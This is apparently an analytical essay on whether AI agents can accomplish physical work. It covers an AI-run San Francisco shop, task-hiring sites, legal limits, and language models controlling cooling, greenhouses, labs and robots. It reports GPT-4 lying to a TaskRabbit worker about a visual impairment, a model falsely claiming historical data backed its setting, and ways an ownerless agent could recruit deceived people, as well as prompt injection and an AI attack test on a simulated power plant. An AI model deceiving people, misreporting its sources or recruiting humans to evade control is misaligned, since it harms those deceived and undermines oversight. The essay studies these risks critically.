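The shop has not made money. Luna estimated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even, or about $15,000 a month, half of it for rent. The shop had lost about $13,000 by late April. Five months after Luna received its $100,000, the balance was $61,186, according to NDTV. An SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) visited on a sunny weekday afternoon in September and found no other customers and a balance of about $60,000.

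These losses are an imperfect test of Luna's management. Many new shops lose money, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit. Johnson told Axios that the staff were not pushing sales (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Barmann suggests that the shop mainly serves to market Andon Labs (*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, 2026). The company also has a commercial reason to publicise both the shop's successes and its funnier failures, because it has begun to offer the software behind its businesses to others, as a research preview with a waiting list.

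Some of the missed sales were clearly Luna's fault, though. Two psychiatry researchers, John Torous and Jill Noorily, tried to buy mugs in June while Luna was offline, but the clerk had no authorisation to take their money. They then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent them payment links that failed and instructions that contradicted each other, and the mugs arrived broken. Letting the clerk use a till would have avoided most of this. The owner of a larger project run by an agent also has to decide what people on site may do when the agent stops answering.

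### How much the workers make up for

The staff correct some of Luna's mistakes by ignoring its instructions. One clerk told IEEE Spectrum that he sometimes disregards a request to check something in the back, because going would leave the shop floor unattended. Luna also keeps mistaking a built-in electrical cover for a loose coaster in photographs, and asks him to remove it. If workers followed an AI's every word through an earpiece, as Lee imagines, they would act on such mistakes.

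The same clerk said he almost felt he was running the shop himself while an AI held a checklist, but he also called Luna a decent manager and praised its flexibility about time off. An employee who spoke to Pirate Wires described his boss as close to a "non-entity" and the job as the easiest he had ever had.

Luna may therefore be getting credit for work that its staff would have done without it. Comparing Andon Market with a similar shop where the same staff had the same budget but no manager would help to settle this. Contractors also fill gaps in their instructions. For example, a good electrician will question a drawing that puts a cable tray through a duct. An agent can rely on this to some extent, but not for decisions that no contractor has all the information to make, such as which of two late deliveries to chase.

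### Software that already directs workers

Software has directed large numbers of workers for years without using language models. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues (2015) called this "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines*, for which they interviewed 21 Uber and Lyft drivers. The app chose a driver for each passenger without a human dispatcher and gave the driver about 15 seconds to accept. It adjusted prices to draw drivers to busy areas and judged drivers by their passenger ratings and acceptance rates. Drivers found ways around the system, for example by switching the app off to avoid requests from a particular area.

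Warehouses use similar systems. In a document published by The Verge in 2019, a lawyer for Amazon said the company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers at one Baltimore warehouse in roughly a year for missing productivity targets. Amazon's system measured each worker's speed and automatically produced warnings and dismissals, although supervisors could override them.

Amazon's software kept applying the attendance policy because such a program only checks each worker against a fixed rule. A few lines of code could have counted the late arrivals at Andon Market and alerted Luna after the third. Some of agents' weaknesses as managers may therefore be easy to fix by giving them the tools that human managers already use.

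Such tools are common in ordinary firms too. An OECD survey published in 2025 asked more than 6,000 managers in six countries whether their firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. About 90% of firms in the United States did, compared with 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include firms whose software only helps with scheduling.

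Ride-hailing is easy to manage with software because every job has the same form, a map gives the route, and if one driver declines, the app can offer the job to another. The driver deals with unexpected problems, such as a closed road or a sick passenger. In warehouses, human managers still train new workers, settle disputes and respond when someone is hurt or a conveyor jams. Building sites have more of these problems and fewer interchangeable workers. If one electrician declines a job, the next qualified one may not be free for months.

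Courts have also begun to examine whether the human who approves a decision really makes it. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic. A European Union directive requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account, and member states must put it into national law by December 2026. Under such a rule, an agent could still recommend the dismissal, as Luna did.

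### Hiring by the task

An agent can pay people for single errands instead of employing staff. In February 2026, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people this way. People list their location, skills and rates. An agent connects to the site through an interface for software, then either books someone or posts a task with a fee and waits for applicants. The person does the job, sends evidence such as a photograph, and receives the fee, which at first was mostly in cryptocurrency.

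Tens of thousands of people registered within days, far more than there were jobs. Registering is free and takes a few minutes, so the number of profiles mainly measures curiosity. The number of completed, paid jobs would be much better evidence of whether agents can get physical work done this way.

Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, offered himself for hire soon after the launch and earned nothing. No agent booked him at $20 an hour, or at $5. Most of the tasks he found promoted AI companies. One offered $110 for delivering flowers to Anthropic, but it turned out to be publicity for a start-up.

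His experience also raises the question of who was really hiring. A request can come through an agent even when a person decided what to ask for, wrote most of the message and supplied the money. Identifying these cases would require logs of what each agent's owner told it to do, because the site's traffic doesn't distinguish them. Who had the idea doesn't affect whether an agent can get flowers across town, but it matters a great deal for measuring how often agents start such projects themselves.

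It is also much easier to hire someone for an errand than for construction. Anyone can deliver flowers, and if the flowers don't arrive, the client has lost $110. A crew that installs switchgear needs licences, insurance, a safe site and several months of reliable payments, and in a labour shortage it can choose its clients.

### The limits on agents as employers and clients

**Legal personality.** An agent cannot own property, employ anyone or answer a lawsuit in its own name, because the law treats it as something that a person or company uses. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed. The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up a company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then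 withdraw, leaving the program in control. Other scholars doubt that courts would allow this, and somebody would still have to set up the company.

An AI agent can make ordinary purchases, such as ordering a pump, on its owner's behalf. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises contracts formed by software even if no person has reviewed them. The contract binds whoever is using the software, so if an agent has no owner, the supplier has nobody to sue. Landlords and lenders care more about this than pump suppliers do, because they depend on the other party for years.

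**Permits.** A planning authority needs an applicant it can hold responsible. For a large building, American states also generally require a licensed engineer or architect to seal the drawings, and they license only people. An agent can hire an engineer, but not just for a signature, because engineers who seal drawings take professional responsibility for them and can lose their licences over bad ones. Andon Labs helped Luna with permits even for a shop.

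**Insurance.** California requires employers to insure their workers against injury, and construction clients usually ask every contractor for proof of insurance. The policy belongs to a person or company, so the agent again needs its owner to take it out. The policy may also exclude losses the agent causes. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

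**Identity checks.** Banks must verify their customers' identities. The IRS generally asks for a named individual who controls a business before it issues an employer identification number, and employers must inspect each new worker's documents and sign a form. Being more intelligent doesn't help an agent pass these checks honestly. Luna never faced most of them because Andon Labs was the employer.

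**Checking finished work.** An agent that hires a fitter has to check whether the fitter did the job. Photographs help, but a model can misread them, as happened with the electrical cover, and workers can fake them. Around the end of 2025, the delivery company DoorDash banned a driver who appeared to have sent an AI-generated picture of an order on a customer's doorstep. A flow reading from the pump is harder to fake. For work that no sensor measures, the agent can pay an independent inspector and hold back part of the price until the defects are fixed, as distant human clients do. This takes as much money and time as it would for a human client.

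Some faults come from the instructions instead of the workmanship. Luna could not reproduce its own logo, a moon with a face, so the versions on the merchandise and on the shop's mural all looked slightly different. Inspecting the paintwork would not have revealed this, because the inconsistency came from the agent.

People sometimes refuse. In a UK AI Security Institute test, a software maintainer rejected an agent's malicious code. Luna predicted that some applicants would lose interest if they learned early that an AI would manage them, and Johnson's worry about scams suggests that this was reasonable. Luna still filled the jobs, but its employees knew that a human company guaranteed their wages, so their willingness does not show that people would rely on an agent alone to pay them.

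An owner can deal with most of these limits on the first day by signing contracts, taking out insurance and employing the workers in its own name. But the need to check the work and keep workers' trust lasts as long as the project.

### Recruiting people without an owner

In the most famous case of an AI system recruiting someone by deception, the system had human help. In 2023, researchers from the group that became METR tested whether GPT-4 could get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots off websites. A researcher operated the TaskRabbit site on the model's behalf. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a visual impairment, and he solved the puzzle. The test showed that a model could produce a convincing lie, but not whether it could open an account, earn the fee or find a worker by itself.

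Human recruiters provide better evidence of what someone can arrange without being there. After a stranger approached her on LinkedIn, Christina Chapman kept laptops at her Arizona home so that North Korean computer workers could log in through them and pass as Americans. American prosecutors say the scheme got these workers jobs at more than 300 companies and brought in over $17 million. A court sent Chapman to prison in 2025. The Russian Wagner Group used the messaging service Telegram to recruit a man who organised a 2024 arson attack on a London warehouse that held aid for Ukraine.

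A competent agent could send the same kind of messages, so these cases support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that an agent doesn't need hands to get people to act. But the recruiters had money, the backing of a state, and experience choosing people who would agree. The recruits also went to prison. Undiscovered schemes don't reach the courts, so we can't tell from the known cases how often such recruiting works.

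Building a data centre through deceived or anonymous recruits is also much harder than getting them to run an errand. The arson took one night, while a building stays in the same place for years and needs inspectors, a grid connection and contractors who expect payment every month. An agent without an owner can't sue a contractor who keeps the deposit and never arrives, and a contractor can walk off the site if the agent misses a payment.

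Such an agent could reduce these difficulties by first finding one person to act as its owner, like the human allies in Karnofsky's argument. Chapman's case suggests that such people exist, but she thought she was dealing with other people. No case shows an agent finding such a person itself and then completing a large physical project.

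## Operating buildings, plants and laboratories through software

An agent that can send commands to the air conditioning can cool a room without hiring anyone. Industrial control systems, which consist of computers, sensors and actuators, already run much of the equipment in large buildings, factories and power stations, such as cooling, power and water systems. Human operators often control this equipment from a screen in another room, and an agent with the same access could do so in much the same way.

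### How a control loop works

A control loop keeps a measured quantity close to a target, called the set point. In a room that should stay at 22 °C, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares the reading with the set point, and an actuator, such as a valve on a cold-water pipe, opens or closes a little. The temperature changes, and the loop repeats.

Most industrial controllers are very simple. The commonest kind, the PID controller, calculates its output from the error, which is the difference between the set point and the reading:

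output = P × (present error) + I × (sum of past errors) + D × (rate at which the error is changing)

An engineer chooses the three constants for each piece of equipment. P sets how strongly the controller reacts to the present error, I increases the response if a small error persists, and D reduces it when the temperature is already moving quickly in the right direction. A cheap chip can do this calculation many times a second, and the same history of readings always gives the same result.

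An agent could choose the set point and leave a PID controller to move the valve, or replace the controller and move the valve itself. The choice matters most when the agent fails. If it sets the room to 23 °C and then disconnects, the controller keeps the room at 23 °C. If it had been moving the valve directly, the valve would stay in its last position while the room grew hotter or colder. Set points are also easier to restrict, because ordinary software can reject any value outside a permitted range.

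### Why slow processes suit language models

A language model takes seconds to answer, which is slow for a controller but often fast enough for a building. In an office 10 metres square and 3 metres high, warming the air by one degree takes about 360 kilojoules of heat. A 2-kilowatt heater would need about three minutes to do this, and longer in practice because it also warms the walls and furniture. An agent can therefore take ten seconds to choose a new set point with little effect on the temperature.

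*Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. One system it describes took about two seconds per decision to control chillers, the machines that cool water for large buildings. According to the review, this is fast enough for deciding every few minutes which chillers should run, but too slow for equipment that needs several corrections a second. Robot joints also need corrections far more often than once every two seconds.

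A process that usually changes slowly can change quickly when something fails. *DCoPilot* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a projection that AI training will raise the average power of a server rack from 8 to 30 kilowatts by 2027. Three such racks in the same office, with the cooling off, would heat the air by one degree every four seconds. The building and the servers would absorb some of the heat, but an agent that takes half a minute per decision would still have very little time to correct a mistake. Operators therefore need fast local controllers and automatic shutdowns however good the model is.

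### How data centres control their cooling

Machine-learning software other than language models has helped to cool Google's data centres for a decade. In 2016 the AI laboratory DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict how changes to pumps, chillers and cooling towers would affect energy use. The networks recommended settings, and people applied them. DeepMind reported that this cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%, which reduced the site's total overhead (the energy that does not go to the computers) by about 15%.

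By 2018 a newer version was controlling the equipment directly. Every five minutes it read the sensors, predicted the results of many combinations of settings, and chose the one that should use the least energy without breaking any safety limit. DeepMind reported energy savings of about 12% at the start and about 30% after nine months, as the system gathered more data.

Google's system discarded any action whose result it could not predict with confidence. The data centre's own control software then checked each remaining action against limits that the operators had set. Operators could take back control at any time, which returned the plant to its ordinary rules. Google also kept the system within a narrower range of conditions than it might have used, which made the savings smaller.

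These are a company's figures for its own product at sites with excellent sensors, so other buildings may save less. In 2022 DeepMind tested similar methods with the equipment maker Trane at two commercial sites and reported savings of about 9% and 13%. Since 2021 Meta has used reinforcement learning to control the air supply in a data-centre pilot, and it reported using 20% less fan energy and 4% less water.

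Most cooling equipment still runs on much simpler software. Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) say in *LC-Opt* that liquid cooling, which dense racks of AI servers increasingly need, largely relies on fixed settings or hand-written rules. Li and colleagues give an example from air cooling, where PID controllers tuned by an engineer adjust the fans inside servers.

Settings chosen by people can fail badly too. In October 2023, a planned upgrade at an Equinix data centre in Singapore left the chilled-water system wrongly configured. The building overheated, which interrupted services at two banks. Singapore's government later told Parliament that a contractor had mistakenly sent a signal to close some valves, and that about 2.5 million payments and cash withdrawals had failed. An agent with access to the same controls could have sent the same signal. DeepMind's system and the Singapore failure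 are both good evidence against the "arms and legs" version of the objection, because in each case commands alone had large physical effects.

### Language models on real equipment

DeepMind trained its networks on records from the plant they would control. General-purpose language models have no such training, and researchers have mostly tried them on very small equipment.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, gave language models the job that a PID controller normally does. The models had to keep the average temperature of two small electric heaters at a set point while a fan blew on one to imitate a fault. One agent proposed a power level for each heater. Other agents checked whether the proposal would bring the temperature closer to the target and stay within the power limit, and sent it back if it failed either check.

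On the real heaters, GPT-3.5's average temperature error was 1.03, compared with 0.76 for a PID controller. The model did worse partly because it took 34 seconds on average to choose an action, and sometimes more than a minute, while the heaters stayed at their previous power. By the time the agents had checked a proposal, the temperatures had changed, which led to more revisions and more delay.

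The researchers then built a simulation of the heaters, known as a digital twin, and paused it for a 30-second planning interval to give the model time to answer. GPT-3.5's error fell to 0.62, but the PID controller's fell to 0.21. The newer GPT-4o had a larger error than GPT-3.5, at 0.82, but made smoother adjustments. Two small open models running on a local computer had errors of about 2.

The models also got the physics wrong. Some of their calculations ignored the heat the heaters lose to the air, and others treated 30 seconds as one large step instead of many small ones. In one series of predictions, the error grew from 0.1 degrees after three seconds to 3.3 degrees after 30.

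A PID controller contains no description of the heaters or the air, yet it performed best by correcting its output as the readings changed. This counts against the premise that controlling a physical process well requires an understanding that only a body can give. It also suggests that an engineer should not use a language model for this calculation at all.

In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz gave models a map of up to 25 states and the permitted moves between them, and asked for a safe sequence of steps from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o was right on the first attempt in at least 80% of cases at every map size, and always found a valid route within five corrections. An ordinary route-finding program would solve this problem perfectly, so the result matters only if a real plant's procedures are too messy to map this way. Some models kept proposing routes that the agents had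 told them to avoid, much as the agent building a T from cubes repeated its failed move.

### A greenhouse and an office

Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, connected GPT-4o to a real greenhouse about the size of a large fish tank, with a live plant inside. The model chose the power of a 100-watt heater and whether to run a fan. In some versions it could also look up records of earlier runs or test settings on a program that predicted the temperature.

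Every version followed the target temperature reasonably well, even the one with no extra tools. The tools changed how the model used the heater but did not reliably reduce the error, and some versions with a predictor kept overshooting near the target. When the researchers also asked the model to use the fan as little as possible, fan use fell, but the versions with a predictor made larger errors whenever the target dropped, because the fan was the main way to cool the greenhouse.

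A plain-language request changed the controller's priorities without new programming, which is an advantage over a PID controller. But the same flexibility allowed the model to make up a setting when it lacked data. The researchers asked it to raise the temperature from 28.4 °C to 31 °C, using an earlier run as a guide. Even though the search for that run's data failed, the model produced a setting of 75% heater power with the fan on, which its output falsely attributed to historical data.

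A short calculation shows that this setting would have cooled the greenhouse when the goal was to warm it. The heater would have supplied 75 watts, while the fan, at its rated flow of 68 cubic metres an hour, would have removed about 130 watts by replacing warm air with air at 22.6 °C. Anyone who read the log could have seen that the model had found no data, and a program that checked each setting against a simple heat equation could have blocked the command.

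*Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (Rasheed, Ravik and San, 2025), by the same researchers, compares the language model with conventional methods, including model predictive control. In that method, software uses a mathematical model of the equipment to predict the effects of many possible actions, applies only the first step of the best plan, then plans again from the new reading. This is a narrow version of what LeCun wants from a world model. The researchers found model predictive control robust and predictable, and reinforcement learning adaptable. They saw the language model's strength as flexible interaction with people, provided it had predictive tools.

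A larger trial took place in a working office. Neubauer and colleagues describe the "Office-in-the-Loop" experiment by Sawada and colleagues, in which a model received heat maps of the room, sensor readings and comments from the occupants, and chose set points for the air conditioning. Over two periods totalling about seven and a half weeks, the version that relied on the language model alone saved 47.9% of energy. This is a large saving, but it comes from a single office, where a poor decision causes only mild discomfort. A data centre has much tighter limits and far more heat to remove.

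All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. Newer ones would probably make fewer physics mistakes, but a model that reasons for longer could be even slower to act.

### Larger systems in simulation

*LC-Opt* provides a detailed simulation based on the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Researchers can use it to test whether a language model can manage the cooling, which few of them could do on a real supercomputer. A controller can change the coolant's temperature and flow, the valves that divide it between groups of servers, and the settings of the cooling towers that release the heat outdoors.

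Naug and colleagues compared controllers on a simulated system with five cabinets of servers. Rules based on an industry standard kept the servers between 20 and 40 °C for 77% of the time. The best reinforcement-learning controller raised this to 96% and cut the cooling towers' average power from 237 to 207 kilowatts. A reinforcement-learning controller that could not adjust the valves did worse than the rules, keeping the servers in range for only 65% of the time.

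The researchers then trained language models on records of the reinforcement-learning controller's decisions. The best, a Qwen model, kept average temperatures lower and used less power than either the rules or the controller it had learned from. Language models that had seen only a few examples did much worse than the trained ones. This fits Reed's argument that models become good at what they practise, although here another program did the practising and the whole experiment took place in simulation.

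Naug and colleagues also hoped that language models could explain the controller's decisions to operators. In one example, a model correctly connected a warmer coolant setting with moderate server temperatures. An expert noted that the model did not explain the other settings or why the coolant was divided as it was. The explanation also mentioned the social benefits of saving energy, which would not help an operator decide whether the valves were set correctly.

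DCoPilot uses the language model less directly to control equipment. The model writes a reward function, a formula that scores how well a controller balances goals such as low energy use and safe temperatures. Reinforcement learning then produces controllers that score well in simulated data centres. Another neural network learns from these controllers to generate a suitable one whenever conditions change, such as when the operator installs more servers. Because the language model writes the reward function in advance, its slow answers do not delay the controllers.

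In tests by Li and colleagues, temperatures under DCoPilot went outside the permitted range by less than 0.2 °C on average, compared with 0.77 to 8.78 °C under the alternatives. In a 40-day test in which the requirements changed twice, controllers that had to retrain let temperatures go up to 4 °C outside the range while they did so. DCoPilot's approach looks like a better use of a language model than asking it to adjust a valve every minute.

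Farming is slower still, and it may take months to find out whether a controller chose well. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) used agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna to manage a simulated wheat field for 241 days. Each day the agents read the weather, soil and crop data and decided whether to water the field, add one of three fertilisers or do nothing. One agent proposed an action and another could change the amount. Ordinary software then checked that the action was allowed, and a third agent reviewed the results.

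The agents produced 4,152 kilograms of grain per hectare, or 69% of what a reinforcement-learning controller achieved in the conditions it had trained for. They also used much less nitrogen and water, applying 68 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare and 21 centimetres of water, compared with the controller's 554 kilograms and 141 centimetres. A farmer might prefer the smaller harvest, depending on the prices of wheat, fertiliser and water.

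Kaushik and colleagues then changed the location, soil and weather without retraining anything. The agents' yield was 6,519 kilograms, compared with 110 for the reinforcement-learning controller. This suggests that broad knowledge from text can help when conditions change. But that controller had trained for less than three hours in a single setting, so the comparison makes conventional methods look less adaptable than they can be. An engineer who expected to move a controller between farms would train it on varied weather and soil.

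### What is in use, and what blocks the rest

Two reviews from 2026 describe similar progress in this work. Neubauer and colleagues examined 66 studies published between 2023 and March 2026. They judged none ready for industry to adopt now and three close to ready. Only four reached a pilot, and none reported sustained use. Of the 15 studies on control, 12 were done only in simulation. One of these 12, on a hospital's chillers, is labelled a field study and reports a 1.9% energy saving over an expert's policy, but according to Neubauer and colleagues it tested the controller on a simulation of the plant.

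*Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of industries, including power grids, logistics and factories. Of the 88 publications it covers, 75% described prototypes or early trials and 9% systems in or near real use. Seventy-one of the systems were meant to assist human users, and only 23 to control something.

Both reviews probably miss some commercial systems, because companies do not always publish what they install. Henkel and colleagues ran their search in September 2025, before most of the models now in use were released. Still, if language models were already running many plants by themselves, Neubauer and colleagues' later search should have found some sign of it.

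Much of the difficulty in using these systems comes from the buildings rather than the model. Old buildings contain equipment from many manufacturers, each with its own names for sensors and controls, and there may be no complete list. An engineer has to identify it all before connecting an advanced controller. Neubauer and colleagues say that this work often costs more than the expected savings, which is also why model predictive control and reinforcement learning remain uncommon in ordinary buildings.

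Language models may be most useful for this paperwork. They can suggest what a cryptic label means, find the right page of a manual, or draft a computer model of a building's energy use. In one study, agents cut the time needed to draft such a model from four hours to nine minutes. An engineer can check the results before they affect any equipment, but the reviewers warn that a building model may run without errors while containing the wrong walls or timetables.

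Other obstacles come from the models themselves. Henkel and colleagues found that researchers' most common complaint was that systems might not work outside test conditions, followed by unstable or invented output and a shortage of good data, then cost and delay. Neubauer and colleagues add that instructing a model in writing to stay within safe limits is not enough to enforce them. They want separate software to block dangerous commands, independent sensors to detect trouble, and a simple controller to take over if the model fails, similar to precautions Google took with a different kind of AI in 2018. None of the studies they reviewed let a language model act alone where a mistake could directly endanger people or equipment.

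Connecting an agent to a plant also creates security problems. An agent may read manuals, work orders and messages from staff, and somebody could hide instructions in any of these. An AI system could also attack a control system it was never given access to. The UK AI Security Institute tests for this with "Cooling Tower", a simulated power plant. Reports in early May 2026 said that no model had completed the test, while later ones said that Claude Mythos Preview had. Even if the later reports are right, completing a simulation is weaker evidence of a model's ability than a successful attack on a working plant, where staff can step in.

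### Advising a warehouse and directing a laboratory

A company can get some of the benefit of an agent without giving it any control. Amazon announced Project Eluna in October 2025 and planned to try it first at a warehouse in Tennessee. The system uses past records and live data from the building to predict where work will pile up and suggest what to do about it. For example, a manager can ask where to move staff to prevent a bottleneck. Because the manager makes the decision and the staff carry it out, Eluna has less direct power than the older Amazon software that automatically issued warnings to slow workers. The announcement shows what Amazon wants from the system, but it is weak evidence of how good the advice is.

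Laboratories can give a model more direct control, because some of their equipment already follows written programs. In 2023 Daniil Boiko, Gabe Gomes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, an agent based on GPT-4. They asked it to carry out two well-known chemical reactions with a robot that measures and mixes small amounts of liquid. Coscientist searched the internet for suitable conditions, calculated the quantities and wrote the robot's program. Its first version used the wrong command for the device that heats and shakes the samples, but it consulted the manual and corrected the mistake. Chemical analysis confirmed that both reactions had worked.

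Coscientist did this without a body of its own or the slow trial and error that a human apprentice needs. However, the reactions were standard ones with plenty of published instructions, and the equipment's makers had already turned the difficult hand movements into commands. The researchers made no decisions for the agent during the experiment, but people had to carry the sample plates from one machine to another.

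### What software cannot reach

An agent can monitor only what somebody has fitted with a sensor, and most buildings have many gaps in their sensor coverage. A dripping joint, a worn belt or a smell of burning may not affect any reading until a machine fails. Staff often find such problems by walking around. Cameras and microphones can detect some of them, but somebody has to install, connect and clean each device.

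A broken sensor can be worse than none, because it may continue to send believable numbers. Suppose a temperature sensor sticks at 21 °C in a server room with a set point of 22 °C. The controller closes the cooling valve because the reading is below the set point, and the servers heat up while the reading stays at 21 °C. A capable agent might notice that a room full of busy servers cannot stay at that temperature for an hour with no cooling. With a second sensor, the agent could see that the readings disagree but might not know which to believe. A third would usually show which one is wrong. If the room has only one sensor, the agent has to rely on indirect evidence, such as the speed of the servers' fans, or ask someone to go and look.

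Models can help find faults, but so far not dependably. Neubauer and colleagues report that extra training raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a standard test of faults in air-handling units from 29.5% to nearly 100%. The model needed separate training for other types of equipment. Its reasoning about causes could also be unreliable even when it identified the fault correctly, so a technician who relies on it may replace a part that works.

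Records can mislead an agent, just as sensors can. According to Neubauer and colleagues, computer models of buildings become outdated as people renovate rooms, replace sensors and change control programs without recording the changes. An agent might then raise the cooling in a storeroom because an old plan shows servers there. A remote human operator might make the same mistake. Either could check by phoning a caretaker who remembers the renovation, if the building still has one.

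Many valves can only be turned by hand. In the earlier example of the cooling pump, the fitter would usually have to close such valves on either side of the old pump before removing it. An owner could fit motors to these valves, but motors cost money and can break, so they make little sense for a valve that somebody turns once in five years.

Engineers also deliberately keep some safety devices independent of software. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the control system commands, and a thermal cut-out can likewise switch off a heater that gets too hot. These devices limit the damage a faulty or hostile agent can do, but they protect only against the dangers their designers anticipated.

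Software can often limit damage until a repair is made. On 19 July 2022, during a record heatwave, several cooling systems failed together at a London data centre that Google used for its cloud services. Google shut down some of its computers to prevent damage and a longer outage. An agent could make and carry out such a decision in seconds, but the room could not return to normal until the cooling was repaired.

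## Language models in control of robots

A robot could do some of the jobs that control software can't, such as closing a hand-operated valve or walking around a plant room to look for leaks. An agent that could control the robot well enough wouldn't need a fitter for these jobs. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in twelve language models in *Claude plays robotics*, using several robots, most of them simulated. Anthropic, which published the study, makes six of the twelve models, but the results include many of those models' failures.

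### Four ways to control a robot

A robot's motors move its joints by applying torque, or turning force. Under direct control, the model sets the torques itself. It reads the robot's sensors, writes a number for every motor and waits for new readings. The humanoid in the study, a simulated Unitree G1, has 29 joints, so each command needs 29 coordinated numbers.

A model can instead write a program that calculates the torques and then runs without the model. It can also design a small neural network, choose a reward, and train the network in simulation with reinforcement learning. Finally, it can use a pretrained robot policy, a network already trained to move the joints, and send it only commands such as a walking speed and a direction.

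Models are far too slow to control a real walking robot directly. Keeping one balanced takes about 83 commands a second, but models that answered without extra reasoning produced only 0.2 to 0.4. Berman and colleagues paused the simulation while each model chose its next command, so their results for legged robots under direct control show what a much faster model might do. Slow answers matter less when the model writes a program to control the robot, because the program can react quickly by itself.

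### What the models managed

Claude Opus 4 had a composite score of 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview, the best model, scored 0.389. The composite averages normalised results from different robots and tasks, so 0.389 doesn't mean that Mythos Preview completed 39% of the tasks. The score is more useful for comparing progress between models.

Several models could write a program that kept a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, balanced for nearly two seconds. Opus 4.6 could also balance it by direct control but could not make it stand up. A humanoid robot was harder to control, and no model could get it up from a collapsed position, either directly or by writing a program. Newer models were better than older ones at balancing it once it was upright.

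In simpler tests, such as balancing a pendulum, newer Claude models gained most of their advantage after the first attempt. They noticed what had gone wrong and changed their approach, which the agent building a T from cubes failed to do. This learning was mostly short-term. When Berman and colleagues deleted all but the opening and the last few steps from the history of an attempt with a robot arm, most models did about as well.

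Each model controlled a simulated robot arm by choosing a movement of the gripper, then receiving new images and force-sensor readings before choosing the next. The arm was bolted down, so it didn't need to balance, and the simulation ran without pauses. Each model made five attempts at each of 40 kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. Mythos Preview succeeded in 11 of its 200 attempts (5.5%), while several models never succeeded. Newer models more often reached or grasped the right object before failing.

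A small change to the interface raised Mythos Preview's success rate on a set of ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The researchers added a red cross that the model could move around the image from the gripper's camera to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. The model and the arm were the same as before, so much of the earlier failure must have come from how the model received information about distance. Depth maps, which contain similar information as a picture, made little difference.

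### Supervising a trained controller

Models completed many more of the kitchen tasks when they worked with MolmoAct, a pretrained policy that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. But MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the models supervising it. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it too often changed or replaced movements that would have worked.

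A supervisor is more useful when the policy fails. Berman and colleagues added three tasks that MolmoAct never completed by itself. Some models made more progress on these than MolmoAct had, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share of them. There were only 12 attempts per task, so this is weak evidence of how much a supervisor can add. An agent in charge of a robot on a building site would often face unfamiliar tasks, but it would also have to recognise the familiar ones and leave them to the policy.

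To make the simulated Go2 walk, the models steered it through an existing policy that controlled its legs. Mythos Preview scored 54 out of 100 across 11 tests of navigation and spatial memory. The main difficulty was keeping track of where the robot was. Telling the model which way the robot faced, in degrees, improved the results in every configuration tested. Models could learn a short course after some practice runs, but neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a longer one, even after 20 practice runs.

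The models also controlled a real Go2. They could find and approach a table marked with a large blue X, though many stopped too far away. Every model failed to take the robot once around the office corridors. Some missed the opening to the next corridor, and others incorrectly concluded that they had already turned into it. In another run, Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the way because it appeared to the left of a mark on the screen. The robot caught a leg in the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table, and somebody had to stop the robot before it hit the glass. These trials were informal, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

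### People and models at the same controls

A person can also steer a robot from a screen, so a language model can be compared directly with a remote person. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Butter-Bench*, using a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms. The operator could drive and turn the robot, take photographs, look at a map, choose a destination and exchange messages with people. The robot's ordinary software handled the movements, so steering needed no separate policy.

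The job was to deliver butter to someone in an office. Five tests covered parts of this job, such as finding the packages by the door and working out which one contained butter, and a sixth covered the whole delivery. Each model tried every test five times. Three people did the same tests through a web page, with the same tools as the models and without knowing the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. The people averaged 95%, while the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40%. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 37% and GPT-5 averaged 30%.

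Humans and models used the same robot and tools, so the difference in their results must come from the operators. The researchers had also designed the interface to suit language models. In one test, the person expecting the butter had moved, and the operator had to notice this and ask where they were. The human operators always did so, but no model did. The models also tended to send the robot away before anyone had confirmed taking the butter. Grok 4, for example, announced its delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. Llama 4 Maverick sometimes refused to fetch the butter because it had no arms, although its instructions had described the robot.

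Sharrock and colleagues also tested Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for robotics. It averaged 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini ER 1.5 may be based on a smaller model, so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives no sign that this kind of training fixed the problem.

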